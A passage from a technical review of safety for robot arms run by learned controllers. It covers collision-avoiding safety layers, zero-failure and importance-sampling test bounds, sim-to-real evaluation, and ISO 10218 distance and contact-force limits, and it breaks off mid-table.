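Standing still is therefore no longer enough. If the hand keeps coming and the gap falls to 0.4 metres, the arm has to retreat at the full 1.6 metres per second. An arm bolted to a bench soon reaches the end of its range and may back into somebody else on the way. A higher decay rate only delays the problem. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 10 per second in a layer that keeps a gripper away from objects. At that rate, our arm could stand still until the hand was 0.56 metres away, rather than 1.2 metres, but would then have to speed up its retreat more suddenly.

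Preventing all contact is often impossible, because a person who wants to touch the arm can usually do so. The usual goal is that the arm is at rest on contact, which depends only on its own braking once it has enough warning. A barrier function can also limit the arm's energy instead of its distance from the person. Zanella, Roozing and Califano (2026), in *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation*, limit only the energy of motion towards the expected point of contact. Their arm reached about four times the peak speed that a limit on total energy allowed. But kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a person who came from an unexpected direction could be hit by an arm with roughly sixteen times the energy allowed by the total limit.

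### Learned arms near people

Thumm and Althoff tested their layer in simulation, with an arm on a workbench and a recorded person who walks up and uses a wrench. With random targets, the moving arm hit the person in about 20% of runs without the layer and in none with it. The arm reached the target in about 65% of runs in both cases. In another 10% or so, the person walked into the stationary arm. The remaining runs timed out, mostly because the person blocked the way.

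In a second experiment, the person stood on the shortest path to the target. The network without the safety layer still collided in about a quarter of the runs late in training and never learned to reach the target reliably. The network with the layer learned to go around the person, probably because collisions no longer cut its practice runs short. The experiment used only one recording, shifted by up to 20 centimetres and one second, so it is weak evidence about how useful the arm would be with real workers. The safety argument doesn't depend on the recording.

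The 2024 layer permits contact as long as the arm's energy stays below a limit that depends on the body part, the shape of the tool and whether the arm could clamp the body part against the table. For an edged tool, the limit for a hand is 0.375 joules if the hand can move away and 0.02 joules if it could be clamped. The arm in the experiments had an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms at the point of contact, so these limits correspond to 0.42 and 0.10 metres per second. The layer treats clamping as impossible if, for example, the space between the arm and the table is wider than the body part, or if every relevant point on the arm is moving away from the table.

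Thumm and colleagues recorded six people stacking blocks, driving screws and doing similar tasks in the arm's workspace, then simulated how much of its path the arm would have completed under different safety rules.

| Rule | Share of path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment before possible contact | 59.2% |
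| Limit contact energy, always assuming clamping | 82.3% |
| Limit contact energy, distinguishing free contact from clamping | 92.6% |

On a real arm with a person working beside it, the last rule achieved 93.7%, compared with 55.9% for stopping before contact. The team also pressed the arm against a force sensor, using four tool shapes and the limits for five body parts, and no measurement exceeded its limit. The arm repeated a simple pick-and-place motion, so these results apply to the safety layer and not to a learned controller.

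The energy limits also assume that people don't move into harmful contact themselves. This assumption is hard to avoid, because a person's moving hand can exceed the limit even when the robot arm is still. A hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms moving at 1.6 metres per second carries 0.77 joules, more than the 0.49 joules allowed for blunt contact.

In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) combined such a layer with two kinds of learned controller: diffusion policies, which generate a sequence of movements by gradually refining random noise, and SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model. The arm took blocks from a moving hand, put a fork into a mouth, and sorted blocks while a person reached for others. Each controller performed each of its tasks 30 times with and without the layer.

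| Task and controller | Time in an unsafe state without the layer | Success without the layer | Success with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 67% | 77% | 80% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 32% | 100% | 97% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 41% | 77% | 80% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 85% | 63% | 63% |

With the layer, the arm was never in an unsafe state, meaning one in which it could have hit the person too hard, whether or not it did. The layer enforces the same condition that the researchers used for scoring, so this result mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The success rates are more informative because they show that stopping the arm barely reduced how often the controllers completed the task. For feeding, the team took these measurements on a printed face with a hole for the mouth and tried a real person only as a demonstration. The energy limit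 for feeding was 0.001 joules, to protect the eye, which would limit an arm with an effective mass of two kilograms to about three centimetres per second.

On the sorting task, the arm succeeded 43% of the time with a layer that used a control barrier function, and 80% with the stop-based layer. Römer and colleagues explain that the barrier function pushes the arm aside into positions that the demonstrations didn't cover, and the network often fails to recover from them. An arm that slows down on its path stays in positions that the demonstrations did cover. This helps only if the network doesn't receive the arm's speed as an input, because the demonstrations didn't cover the reduced speeds.

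In simulation, the largest loss came from converting the network's commands into joint motions, which lowered average success from 91% to 70% before the layer had stopped anything. With the stops switched on, average success was 69% to 72%. Engineers who measure only the total loss may therefore blame the safety rule for a problem in the conversion.

### Layers around vision-language-action models

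Apart from the SmolVLA handovers, the recent experiments with vision-language-action models have mostly tested the protection of objects. In Hu and colleagues' layer, a vision-language model identifies the obstacle that matters most, a learned detector finds it in the camera image, and depth measurements give its position and size. A control barrier function then keeps the gripper away from it. In 1,600 simulated runs, the layer raised the share without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, because the arm knocked over fewer obstacles that then hid the target. But on long tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

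Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot collide if the safety layer has found the right obstacle and enclosed all of it. The arm still hit something in almost a third of the runs. They attribute these collisions to errors in perception and to parts of the arm that the layer doesn't protect.

In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) extended the protection to the wrist and forearm and tracked obstacles as they moved. Collisions fell from 65.6% to 27.3% of runs, and task success hardly changed (62.9% and 61.4%). Moving the obstacle by a millimetre counted as a collision, so many of these collisions were slight. The share of runs with recorded contact between arm and obstacle fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. A small physical arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the layer and 11 of 16 without it.

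These results are weak evidence of safety near people, because the simulated obstacles moved at only five centimetres per second. The tracker updated the obstacles' positions every quarter of a second, and they moved just over a centimetre between updates. A hand moving at 1.6 metres per second would travel 40 centimetres in that time.

A safety layer that predicts an accident also needs a safe alternative, and the network may not offer one. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a layer that could run an exact copy of the simulation to see what each motion would lead to, which no real robot can do. This raised the share of safe runs by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across eight combinations of model and benchmark, but in one combination still only 63.4% of runs were safe.

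*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) therefore builds the barrier condition into the process that generates the motions. On Hu and colleagues' benchmark, 82.8% of runs were free of collisions and 81.6% succeeded. Both rates are higher than those of the separate layers, but the safety mechanism depends on the network's computation, which makes it harder to verify independently.

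### How safety layers fail

The safety layer can't protect anyone its sensors don't detect. Thumm and colleagues located people with a motion-tracking system, which few factories or homes will have. A layer that uses cameras may also protect the wrong object. In 6 of 624 runs, Agarwal's system gave the obstacle a plausible but wrong name and guarded a different object, while the average collision rate showed no change. *Interactive Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes a layer that instead uses proximity sensors mounted on the robot. These sensors don't need to recognise a person, but they must detect one early enough for the robot to stop. If such a sensor had a range of 20 centimetres, a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second would cover that distance in 0.125 seconds. An arm that needs 0.225 seconds to stop would still be moving on contact.

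Thumm and Althoff's safety layer calculates each stop one step ahead, so the arm can follow the stop it already has if a new result arrives late. A check takes on average 0.5 of the 4 milliseconds available, but engineers need to measure the slowest case. Layers that solve an optimisation problem at each step can also find no permitted command. When this happens, Agarwal's software executes the network's original command and records the event, which removes the protection when the arm has no safe option. An emergency stop would be a better default for an arm on a bench.

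**Harmful stops.** The induction proof assumes that a stopped arm is harmless, but a fork that stops inside a mouth can still injure someone who turns their head. Thumm and colleagues added a separate reaction for hands pinned against a table, which responds to the contact within 0.1 seconds. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that stopping midway through an action can itself create risks, and recommends planning approved ways to end each action, then interrupting the robot at random moments to test whether it follows them.

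A network trained with a safety layer gets no training data from the accidents the layer prevents, so it may not learn to avoid them. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), simulated robots trained with a layer collided in 98.3% of runs after the experimenters removed it. Adding a training step that taught the network to imitate the layer's corrections reduced this to zero with three robots, but with 16 robots, collisions occurred in 2% to 13% of runs.

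*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) acknowledges that the network depends on the layer but sees no problem if the layer stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports this view with a theoretical result that a network trained and used with the same layer can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety limits in mind. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) adds that such a network learns to avoid triggering the layer needlessly, whereas one trained without it may keep attempting unsafe actions.

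Training the network with the layer is therefore sensible, as long as the safety analysis doesn't count the network as a backup. Engineers should assume that if the layer fails, the next dangerous situation will end in a collision. They should also repeat the performance tests whenever they change the layer, because the network has adapted to the old one.

### Should AI carry a safety function?

EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) calls for safety systems independent of the AI that steers the robot. This makes sense because networks lack the known failure rates of relays, and a layer that shares the controller's weaknesses may fail at the same moment. The layer in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) has this risk because it uses the vision-language-action model's own attention to find what the arm should avoid. If the model fails to detect an object,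 the layer probably will too.

Stackpole (2026), in *Autonomy Demands Safety*, reports that industrial safety systems are adopting AI to allow closer cooperation between people and machines. Many proposed safety layers already depend on AI, including those of Hu and colleagues and of Agarwal. Simple sensors can detect that something is present but often can't identify it. Thumm and colleagues' limits for blunt contact are 0.11 joules for the face and 1.3 joules for the forearm, which correspond to speeds of 0.23 and 0.78 metres per second for their robot arm. A safety layer that can't tell a face from a forearm has to apply the lower speed to both.

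The dispute is easier to settle if we separate the safety decision from perception. Deciding whether a motion is safe takes only geometry and braking distances, so there is little reason to use a network for it. *Turning Safety into Competence* uses a learned filter and a learned fallback, but engineers then have to verify another network. Perception is harder to do without a network.

How much performance a company loses without learned perception depends on the rule it can use instead. In Thumm and colleagues' comparison, an arm that never exceeded 0.25 metres per second and had no information about where people were completed 38.5% of its path, compared with 92.6% for an arm whose safety layer used their positions. Even at that low speed, a heavy arm or a sharp tool can injure someone.

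A reasonable compromise is to let a network slow the arm down but not speed it up, unless tests have shown how often it misses people. If the network misses someone, the arm still stays within the limits set by the simpler sensors or the fixed speed cap. This compromise gives up most of the productivity that learned perception could add. To recover it, developers need evidence that the network detects people reliably enough, and standards for AI in safety functions will affect how much evidence they need.

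## Testing in simulation and on hardware, and how much it can show

A safety layer depends on sensors that detect people and brakes that act in time, and engineers need tests to find out how well both work. Tests can also cover the whole machine, including parts nobody has modelled. But the number of runs is always limited, and engineers can use a short formula to calculate how strong a claim those runs support.

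### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a robot fails with the same unknown probability *p* in every run, independently of all other runs. The probability that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers rule out every value of *p* that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest remaining value satisfies:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05  
*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

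*p* ≈ 3/*n*

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. The 95% confidence describes the test procedure, in that a robot with a failure rate above the bound would pass at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that this particular robot has a 95% probability of being safe.

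If 300 handovers produce no dangerous contact, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of one is about 1% per handover. Stricter claims need much longer tests. Supporting a claim of performance level d, which allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours, would take about three million hours of testing without such a failure. A hundred arms working two shifts would need seven and a half years to complete them.

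In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to cars. US drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so an automated car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it is at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so the same fleet could test for those in two months. At a 50% confidence level, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, 64 million miles without a fatality would be enough, but a car slightly worse than human drivers would pass almost half the time.

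The formula also assumes that the runs resemble later use. Mulkana and colleagues' 360 handovers involved only twelve people. If a fault affects some people every time and others never, the test amounts to only twelve independent runs. The exact formula then gives 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22%, so the arm could be dangerous for more than one person in five. More handovers with the same people would not lower that figure.

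### What a failure does to the bound

If one run fails, testers look for the largest *p* that gives at least a 5% chance of one failure or none:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *n p* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 4.74/*n*

The same method works for any number of failures.

| Failures | Bound | After 300 handovers | Miles to match human drivers' fatality rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*n* | 1.0% | 275 million |
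| 1 | 4.74/*n* | 1.6% | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30/*n* | 2.1% | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75/*n* | 2.6% | 711 million |

A single failure raises the bound on the failure rate by more than half. To support a claim of 1%, the arm would then need 474 handovers in total, with no second failure. These figures hold only if the testers set the length of the test in advance. A team that extends the test after every failure and stops once the results look good enough will pass unsafe machines more than 5% of the time. If the team repairs the fault, it has a new system and has to count handovers from zero again.

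Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes far longer than showing that it is no worse, because the test has to distinguish two similar rates. According to Kalra and Paddock, a car with 20% fewer fatalities than human drivers would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Their hypothetical test fleet would take five centuries to drive that far.

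### Searching for failures

To find failures in fewer runs, a falsification tool simulates a situation, defined for example by the hand's starting point and speed, and calculates the margin by which the run satisfies the property. It then tries situations that should reduce the margin, until it finds a violation or runs out of time.

A poorly chosen margin can fail to guide the search towards failures. For example, the handover arm must be at rest within 0.3 seconds when a hand comes nearer than half a metre. Under the usual scoring, almost every run in which the arm stops in time has a margin of 0.02, whether it needed 0.05 seconds or 0.29, so the tool can't use the margin to identify the runs that came close to failing. Scoring runs by the arm's stopping time would solve this.

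Failures that need several rare conditions at once are also hard to find. Suppose a robot arm hits a person's hand only when the light is unusually low and the network produces an unusual movement, each of which happens in one run in 1,000. A tool that searches only for the movement still depends on the low light occurring by chance. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) therefore describes a generative model that produces the surroundings and the robot's behaviour together and shifts both towards failure. The search relies on a second model to rank situations by danger. If that model ranks a dangerous situation as harmless, the search moves away from it.

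Falsification depends on a realistic simulator and on searching the right range of situations. If the range includes hands moving at six metres per second, the tool will find collisions that no worker could cause. A search may also find the same fault repeatedly and miss another. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, note that common methods cover only a limited part of the possible failures. The number of failures found does not measure how often they would occur at work.

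### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates that frequency. Testers simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur in normal use, then correct for this by giving each failure a weight:

weight = share of the situation in normal use / share of the situation in the test

Suppose one handover in 1,000 involves a hand that reaches in from the side, and the arm fails in one of every 100 such cases. The overall failure rate is one in 100,000, so testers would need about a million ordinary runs to see ten failures. If they instead run 2,000 simulations and use side reaches in half of them, they can also expect ten failures, each with a weight of about 0.001/0.5 = 0.002:

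estimated failure rate = 10 × 0.002 / 2,000 = 0.00001

Suppose the arm also fails whenever someone reaches from the front wearing a reflective glove, which happens once in 10,000 handovers. The true failure rate is then eleven times the estimate. But only about 1,000 of the simulations involve reaches from the front, so there is a 90% chance that none of them includes the glove. The testers would see a stable estimate and no sign of a problem. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn that general-purpose methods can underestimate risk in this way without any diagnostic check revealing it.

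Dietrich and colleagues address this by always including some ordinary runs, which limits how large a weight can get, and by calculating an upper bound that holds for a finite number of runs. At 95% confidence, their bound for *N* runs can't be lower than about:

8.6 × largest possible weight / *N*

In the glove example, half of the runs are ordinary, so the largest possible weight is 2 and the bound is about 0.86%. This bound is correct despite the glove, but it is 860 times the estimate and weaker than the 0.15% that 2,000 ordinary runs without a failure would support. The method helps when failures are common enough to measure. On a cruise-control problem, its bound approached the true failure rate faster than the standard bound did. Importance sampling can therefore measure a suspected hazard with relatively few runs, but a guarantee against unsuspected hazards still takes a very large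 number.

Choosing the right situations to test is also hard for a complex robot. According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), the methods for choosing them need many examples of failures before they can learn where failures occur. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reports that earlier methods also don't scale to systems with many variables that make long sequences of decisions. Its method adapts the sampling to the system's current state and gave more accurate estimates of failure probability on four test systems.

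### Scenario libraries

A scenario library is a fixed collection of situations that every version of a controller has to pass. It is easy to reuse and makes versions easy to compare, but it can miss a new version's failures if no situation in the collection triggers them. Arief and colleagues point out that collections drawn from crash databases contain only what has happened to human drivers. In Tempe, the software in Uber's test car lost its record of where a pedestrian had been walking when it changed her classification from vehicle to bicycle. Human drivers don't make that mistake, so a library of their crashes would be unlikely to test for it.

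Developers may also tune a controller until it passes every scenario in the library but few others. Testers can reduce this risk by adding failures found through falsification to the library and by keeping some scenarios secret from the developers.

### Measuring the sim-to-real gap

Most of these methods need thousands of runs, so testers use a simulator, and the results apply to the simulated machine. The real machine may encounter different friction, lighting or contact forces. Testers can measure the effect of these differences with paired runs, setting up the same situation on hardware and in simulation and comparing the outcomes.

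Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use the pairs to correct a larger set of simulations:

estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

For example, if the real robot scores 0.62 on the paired runs and its simulated copy scores 0.70, the simulated score is 0.08 too high. If many further simulations average 0.68, the estimate is 0.68 − 0.08 = 0.60. The researchers tested this method with a Franka arm that picked up toy food and other objects. They used 60 pairs for each estimate and compared the result with an estimate from hardware alone. The two controllers were a diffusion policy trained only on tomatoes and π₀, a large pretrained robot model.

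| Controller | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π₀, three starting positions | −0.05 | none |

The last two rows use the same robot, network and simulator, and differ only in whether the researchers included the most difficult starting position. That position was hard both in simulation and on hardware, but within the easier ones the simulator couldn't predict which runs would go badly. A good correlation may therefore show only that the simulator can distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. Testers should measure the correlation again for the situations that matter for safety.

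The savings also apply to average performance and not to rare injuries. A simple inequality shows why simulation can't replace hardware for those:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of runs that pass in simulation but fail on hardware

Suppose the arm never fails in ten million simulations, and hardware and simulation both succeed in all 300 paired runs. The bound on simulated failures is then practically zero, but the bound on hardware failures that the simulation misses is still 1%, and more simulations don't lower it. To claim a failure rate below 1%, testers need more hardware runs or a separate argument that the simulator leaves out nothing dangerous.

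### Statistically verified regions

A study from August 2026 shows how far simulation can extend a mathematical guarantee. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, trained small controllers for a cartpole (a cart that balances an upright pole) and a quadrotor. They began with a simplified linear model of each machine and used a Lyapunov function to calculate a region of starting states from which a conventional controller is certain to stay within its limits. Then they repeated the following steps:

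1. They trained a network on a set of starting states and disturbances from the current region.
2. They tested it on fresh random samples from the same region.
3. If any sample broke a safety limit or fell short of the required performance, they added it to the training set, retrained and started the test again from zero.
4. If none did, they enlarged the region in one direction and continued from step 1.

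The final regions were 6.14 times the size of the mathematically certified region for the cartpole and 224.04 times for the quadrotor. The second figure sounds far more impressive, but the quadrotor's state has twelve variables and the cartpole's only four. If these factors measure volume, the average increase per variable is the same:

6.14^(1/4) ≈ 1.57 and 224.04^(1/12) ≈ 1.57

In both cases, the network can therefore start from ranges about 57% wider on average.

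The guarantee is that, with 99% confidence, at most 1% of the simulated scenarios in the region lead to a violation. This requires 459 successful runs under the zero-failure formula. The guarantee covers a fixed length of time and the simulator's own disturbances, and it allows some failures, whereas the original certificate allows none within its model. The quadrotor's original certified region makes up only 0.45% of its enlarged region, so a controller could fail everywhere in the original region and still meet the 1% limit for the enlarged one. The researchers tested the original regions separately and found no violations there either. Anyone who uses this method should also run separate tests on the states in which a robot spends most of its time.

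In the same study, networks trained by standard reinforcement learning reached similar average rewards, but in the original regions they broke a limit in 3% to 14% of cartpole runs and 5% to 48% of quadrotor runs.

On the physical machines, the final networks did better than the mathematically certified controller. When the cart started ten centimetres off centre, the network trained with simulated noise settled in 1.2 seconds, while the certified controller took 19 seconds. With a large fan blowing at the quadrotor, the networks completed the course and the certified controller failed. But statistical verification alone didn't guarantee success. A network that had passed only the test on the first, smaller region couldn't stabilise the real cartpole, and both quadrotor networks from that stage failed in a second, more detailed simulator.

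Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for successful transfer to hardware. That is plausible, but the later networks had also trained longer and on harder cases, which alone could explain the improvement. The hardware experiments included only a few runs per condition, too few to estimate a failure rate.

### Judging a controller by its recorded runs

Sakano and colleagues designed ROVER for regulators who have no access to a controller's weights or training. The regulator writes rules in temporal logic, records 100 runs and calculates how often and how badly the controller breaks each rule. The developers use the scores to retrain the controller.

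In the racing game, the retrained car broke the rule about returning to the track in one run out of 100, so the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate is 4.7%. All the runs used the same track and conditions and differed only because of randomness in the controller, so the bound doesn't apply to other tracks. Sakano and colleagues state that ROVER doesn't address coverage or rare events, and regulators would have to choose the test situations by other means.

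Tests on a small wheeled robot show the limits of relying on simulated records. After retraining, the robot followed the rule against long, sharp turns in 36% of simulated runs, up from 9%. The real robot's path also became smoother, but it turned more often than in simulation, although the researchers had halved its speed and used a smaller area. ROVER can show a regulator that a controller breaks a rule, which is enough to reject it, but a good score is much weaker evidence for approval.

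### Proofs against tests

Some engineers doubt that proofs about simplified models show much about real machines. The quadrotor in the fan's wind supports this doubt, since its certificate was correct for a model that didn't match the conditions. In another example, Dietrich and colleagues took a set of starting states calculated to be safe for a car braking at 8 metres per second squared, and tested it with braking at 3. From 20 metres per second, a car stops in 25 metres at the first rate and 67 at the second, so the set included starts that led to collisions. Arief and colleagues add that formal verification can't cover every possible course of events in a complex model.

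The opposing argument is that tests can't run long enough to measure rare harms. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test drives alone can't establish safety before cars go on sale. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider a car meant to be a hundred times safer than human drivers. By the zero-failure formula, demonstrating this would take 27.5 billion miles without a fatality.

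The two sides mostly worry about different errors. A wrong value for braking or friction affects almost every run, so a short hardware test usually reveals it. If it causes failures in 10% of runs, the chance of missing it in 30 runs is only 4%. A rare combination of ordinary conditions may never occur in a test, but a proof covers it as long as the model includes those conditions. The hardest case for both methods is a rare event outside the model, such as a glove that makes the camera lose a hand once in 100,000 reaches. The proof doesn't cover it, and a test of reasonable length will probably not include it.

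### What combined evidence can claim

Engineers can reduce the problem by testing the assumptions of a proof separately. If they have proved that an arm is at rest before a hand reaches it, provided the sensors detect the hand, they need to test only how often the sensors miss one. With an arm that performs a thousand handovers in an eight-hour shift, they can record 30,000 reaches in 240 hours and compare each with an independent measurement. If the sensors miss none, the bound is one miss in 10,000 reaches. Engineers can also test every new version of the detection network on the same recordings, provided nobody trains on them.

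This is still far from enough, because one miss in 10,000 reaches could mean one every 80 hours. A second sensor with the same test result would help if the two fail independently:

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 × 125 reaches per hour ≈ one joint miss in 800,000 hours

That is close to the limit for level d, and it took 240 hours of recording instead of three million hours of operation. Each bound can be wrong 5% of the time, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90%. But the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the two sensors fail independently. If glare blinds both sensors once in a million reaches, they miss a hand together every 8,000 hours, and the recordings would probably not show it. Engineers therefore need a physical reason to expect independent failures, for example that one sensor is a camera and the other a radar.

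Zhao and colleagues combine proofs and tests in another way. They start from how confident the assessors are, before any road test, that the car meets the goal of being a hundred times safer than human drivers. This confidence could come from a verified safety layer. The researchers then make the most pessimistic assumptions compatible with it and calculate how many fatality-free miles would give 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. With 90% prior confidence, the odds must rise from 9:1 to 19:1:

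19 = 9 × e^((1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) *n*), so *n* ≈ 69 million miles

With 10% prior confidence, the car must drive 476 million miles. With 50%, the formula gives 273 million, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure. With 95%, it requires no driving. Because the conclusion can depend so heavily on the prior, assessors should have to justify the one they choose. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similarly verified systems proved free of safety faults after long use, but there is probably too little experience with safety layers around learned controllers to support a prior of 90%.

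The method is more practical for less demanding claims. If engineers are already 90% confident that an arm fails in at most one handover in 10,000, they need about 75 successful handovers, instead of 300, to claim a failure rate below 1%. Once failures occur, however, the method's pessimistic assumptions mean that much more testing is needed. In one example with 43 fatalities, the car must drive 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion under the standard method.

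A software update also weakens the evidence. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If assessors are 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If they are only 80% confident, it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed. The proof for an unchanged safety layer still holds, but the new network may put the machine in different dangerous situations, so engineers still need to test whether the layer handles those as well as it handled the old ones.

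## Verifying industrial robot arms that share space with workers

Industrial arms have more detailed safety rules than the other three kinds of machine, and many of these rules contain numbers that engineers can turn directly into properties to verify. The central standard is ISO 10218, whose 2025 edition is its first major revision since 2011. Its limits on distance, speed and contact force apply whether a hand-written program or a neural network moves the arm. But engineers usually check these limits by measuring the arm along its programmed path, which a learned controller does not have.

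### The arm and the application

Part 1 of the standard covers the arm as the manufacturer sells it, and Part 2 covers what a company builds with it. Nelson Shea (2025) explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* that a robot application consists of the gripper or tool, the intended use, the task program and the workpieces. It becomes a robot cell once safeguards protect people from it. The safeguards can be fences, scanners, light curtains or the arm's own safety functions.

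The 2011 edition of Part 1 required only a few safety functions, and the new edition requires more than 20. Nelson Shea, who works for the manufacturer Universal Robots and chaired the group behind the standard, writes that every manufacturer still has gaps to close. She expects ISO to withdraw the old edition in spring 2027.

Part 1 also divides robots into two classes with different safety function requirements. Class I is for small, weak arms, and most factory arms belong to Class II. The standard specifies a test of the maximum force that a Class I robot can exert, according to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the US standards institute ANSI.

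The new edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, explain that only an application can now count as collaborative, and only after verification and validation. They illustrate why with an accident at a chess tournament in Moscow, where a robot arm broke a seven-year-old's finger. The arm had a force-limiting mode, but certifying the arm alone would not have covered its rigid gripper, the lack of sensors to detect people, or a risk assessment that had not allowed for a child's unpredictable movements.

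The accident also falls outside the standard's scope. Part 2 excludes places open to the public, healthcare, service robots and machines that lift people (ISO, 2025). It also doesn't cover the hazards created by a mobile platform's movement when an arm is mounted on one.

The standard describes three methods for applications where people and robots share a space. In hand guiding, a worker steers the arm directly, which leaves little for a network to control. Speed and separation monitoring stops the arm before anyone can reach it. Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps it below the threshold of pain.

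### Keeping a distance

The distance formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that ISO (2016) published as a supplement to the older edition. The arm must begin to stop when a person is nearer than:

*S* = *v*ₕ (*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ *T*ᵣ + *d*ₛ + *C* + *Z*

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed and *v*ᵣ the arm's speed towards the person. *T*ᵣ is the reaction time from the sensor to the start of braking, *T*ₛ the stopping time and *d*ₛ the distance the arm covers while it brakes. *C* is how far someone can reach into the monitored area before the sensor responds, and *Z* is the combined error in the positions of person and arm. If the system doesn't measure how fast people move, engineers must assume 1.6 metres per second.

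Suppose the reaction time is 0.1 seconds and the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop from 1 metre per second. From a quarter of that speed, the same braking stops it in 0.075 seconds.

| Part of the distance | Arm at 1.0 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement until the arm is at rest | 64 cm | 28 cm |
| Arm's movement before braking | 10 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Arm's movement while braking | 15 cm | 0.9 cm |
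| Reach before detection | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Position errors | 6 cm | 6 cm |
| **Total** | **105 cm** | **47.4 cm** |

The person's own movement makes up most of the distance in both cases, so a slower reaction increases it considerably. Each additional tenth of a second adds 26 centimetres at the higher speed. If a neural network locates the worker and takes 0.2 seconds longer than a laser scanner, the arm has to begin stopping when the worker is half a metre farther away. The computing time of the network that steers the arm isn't part of the formula, as long as the stop signal bypasses that network.

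This method suits tasks in which people only occasionally come near the arm, because a worker who hands parts to it can't stay a metre away. Closer work needs a limit on contact.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

An engineer can limit the arm's speed at contact but can't command the contact force in advance. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct how ISO/TS 15066 converts a force limit into a speed limit. The model treats the arm as a mass *m*ᵣ, the body part as a mass *m*ₕ and the tissue between them as a spring of stiffness *k*.

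Suppose the arm arrives at speed *v* and the body part is at rest. The tissue compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Momentum stays the same, so this common speed is:

*v*₁ = *m*ᵣ *v* / (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ)

By that moment, the two masses have lost kinetic energy, and the model assumes that all of it is in the compressed tissue:

½ *m*ᵣ *v*² − ½ (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ) *v*₁² = ½ *μ* *v*², with *μ* = *m*ᵣ *m*ₕ / (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ)

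A spring that pushes back with force *F* stores an energy of *F*²/(2*k*). Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

*v* = *F* / √(*μ* *k*)

The specification estimates the arm's effective mass as half of its moving mass plus the load. An arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load therefore counts as 12 kilograms. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the constants for the human body. A hand has a force limit of 140 newtons for sustained pressure, and the limit doubles to 280 newtons for an impact shorter than half a second. With a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 0.6 kilograms, the result is:

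*μ* = 12 × 0.6 / 12.6 ≈ 0.57 kg  
*v* = 280 / √(0.57 × 75,000) ≈ 1.35 m/s

The same calculation gives very different speeds for other parts of the body.

| Body part | Impact limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Permitted speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
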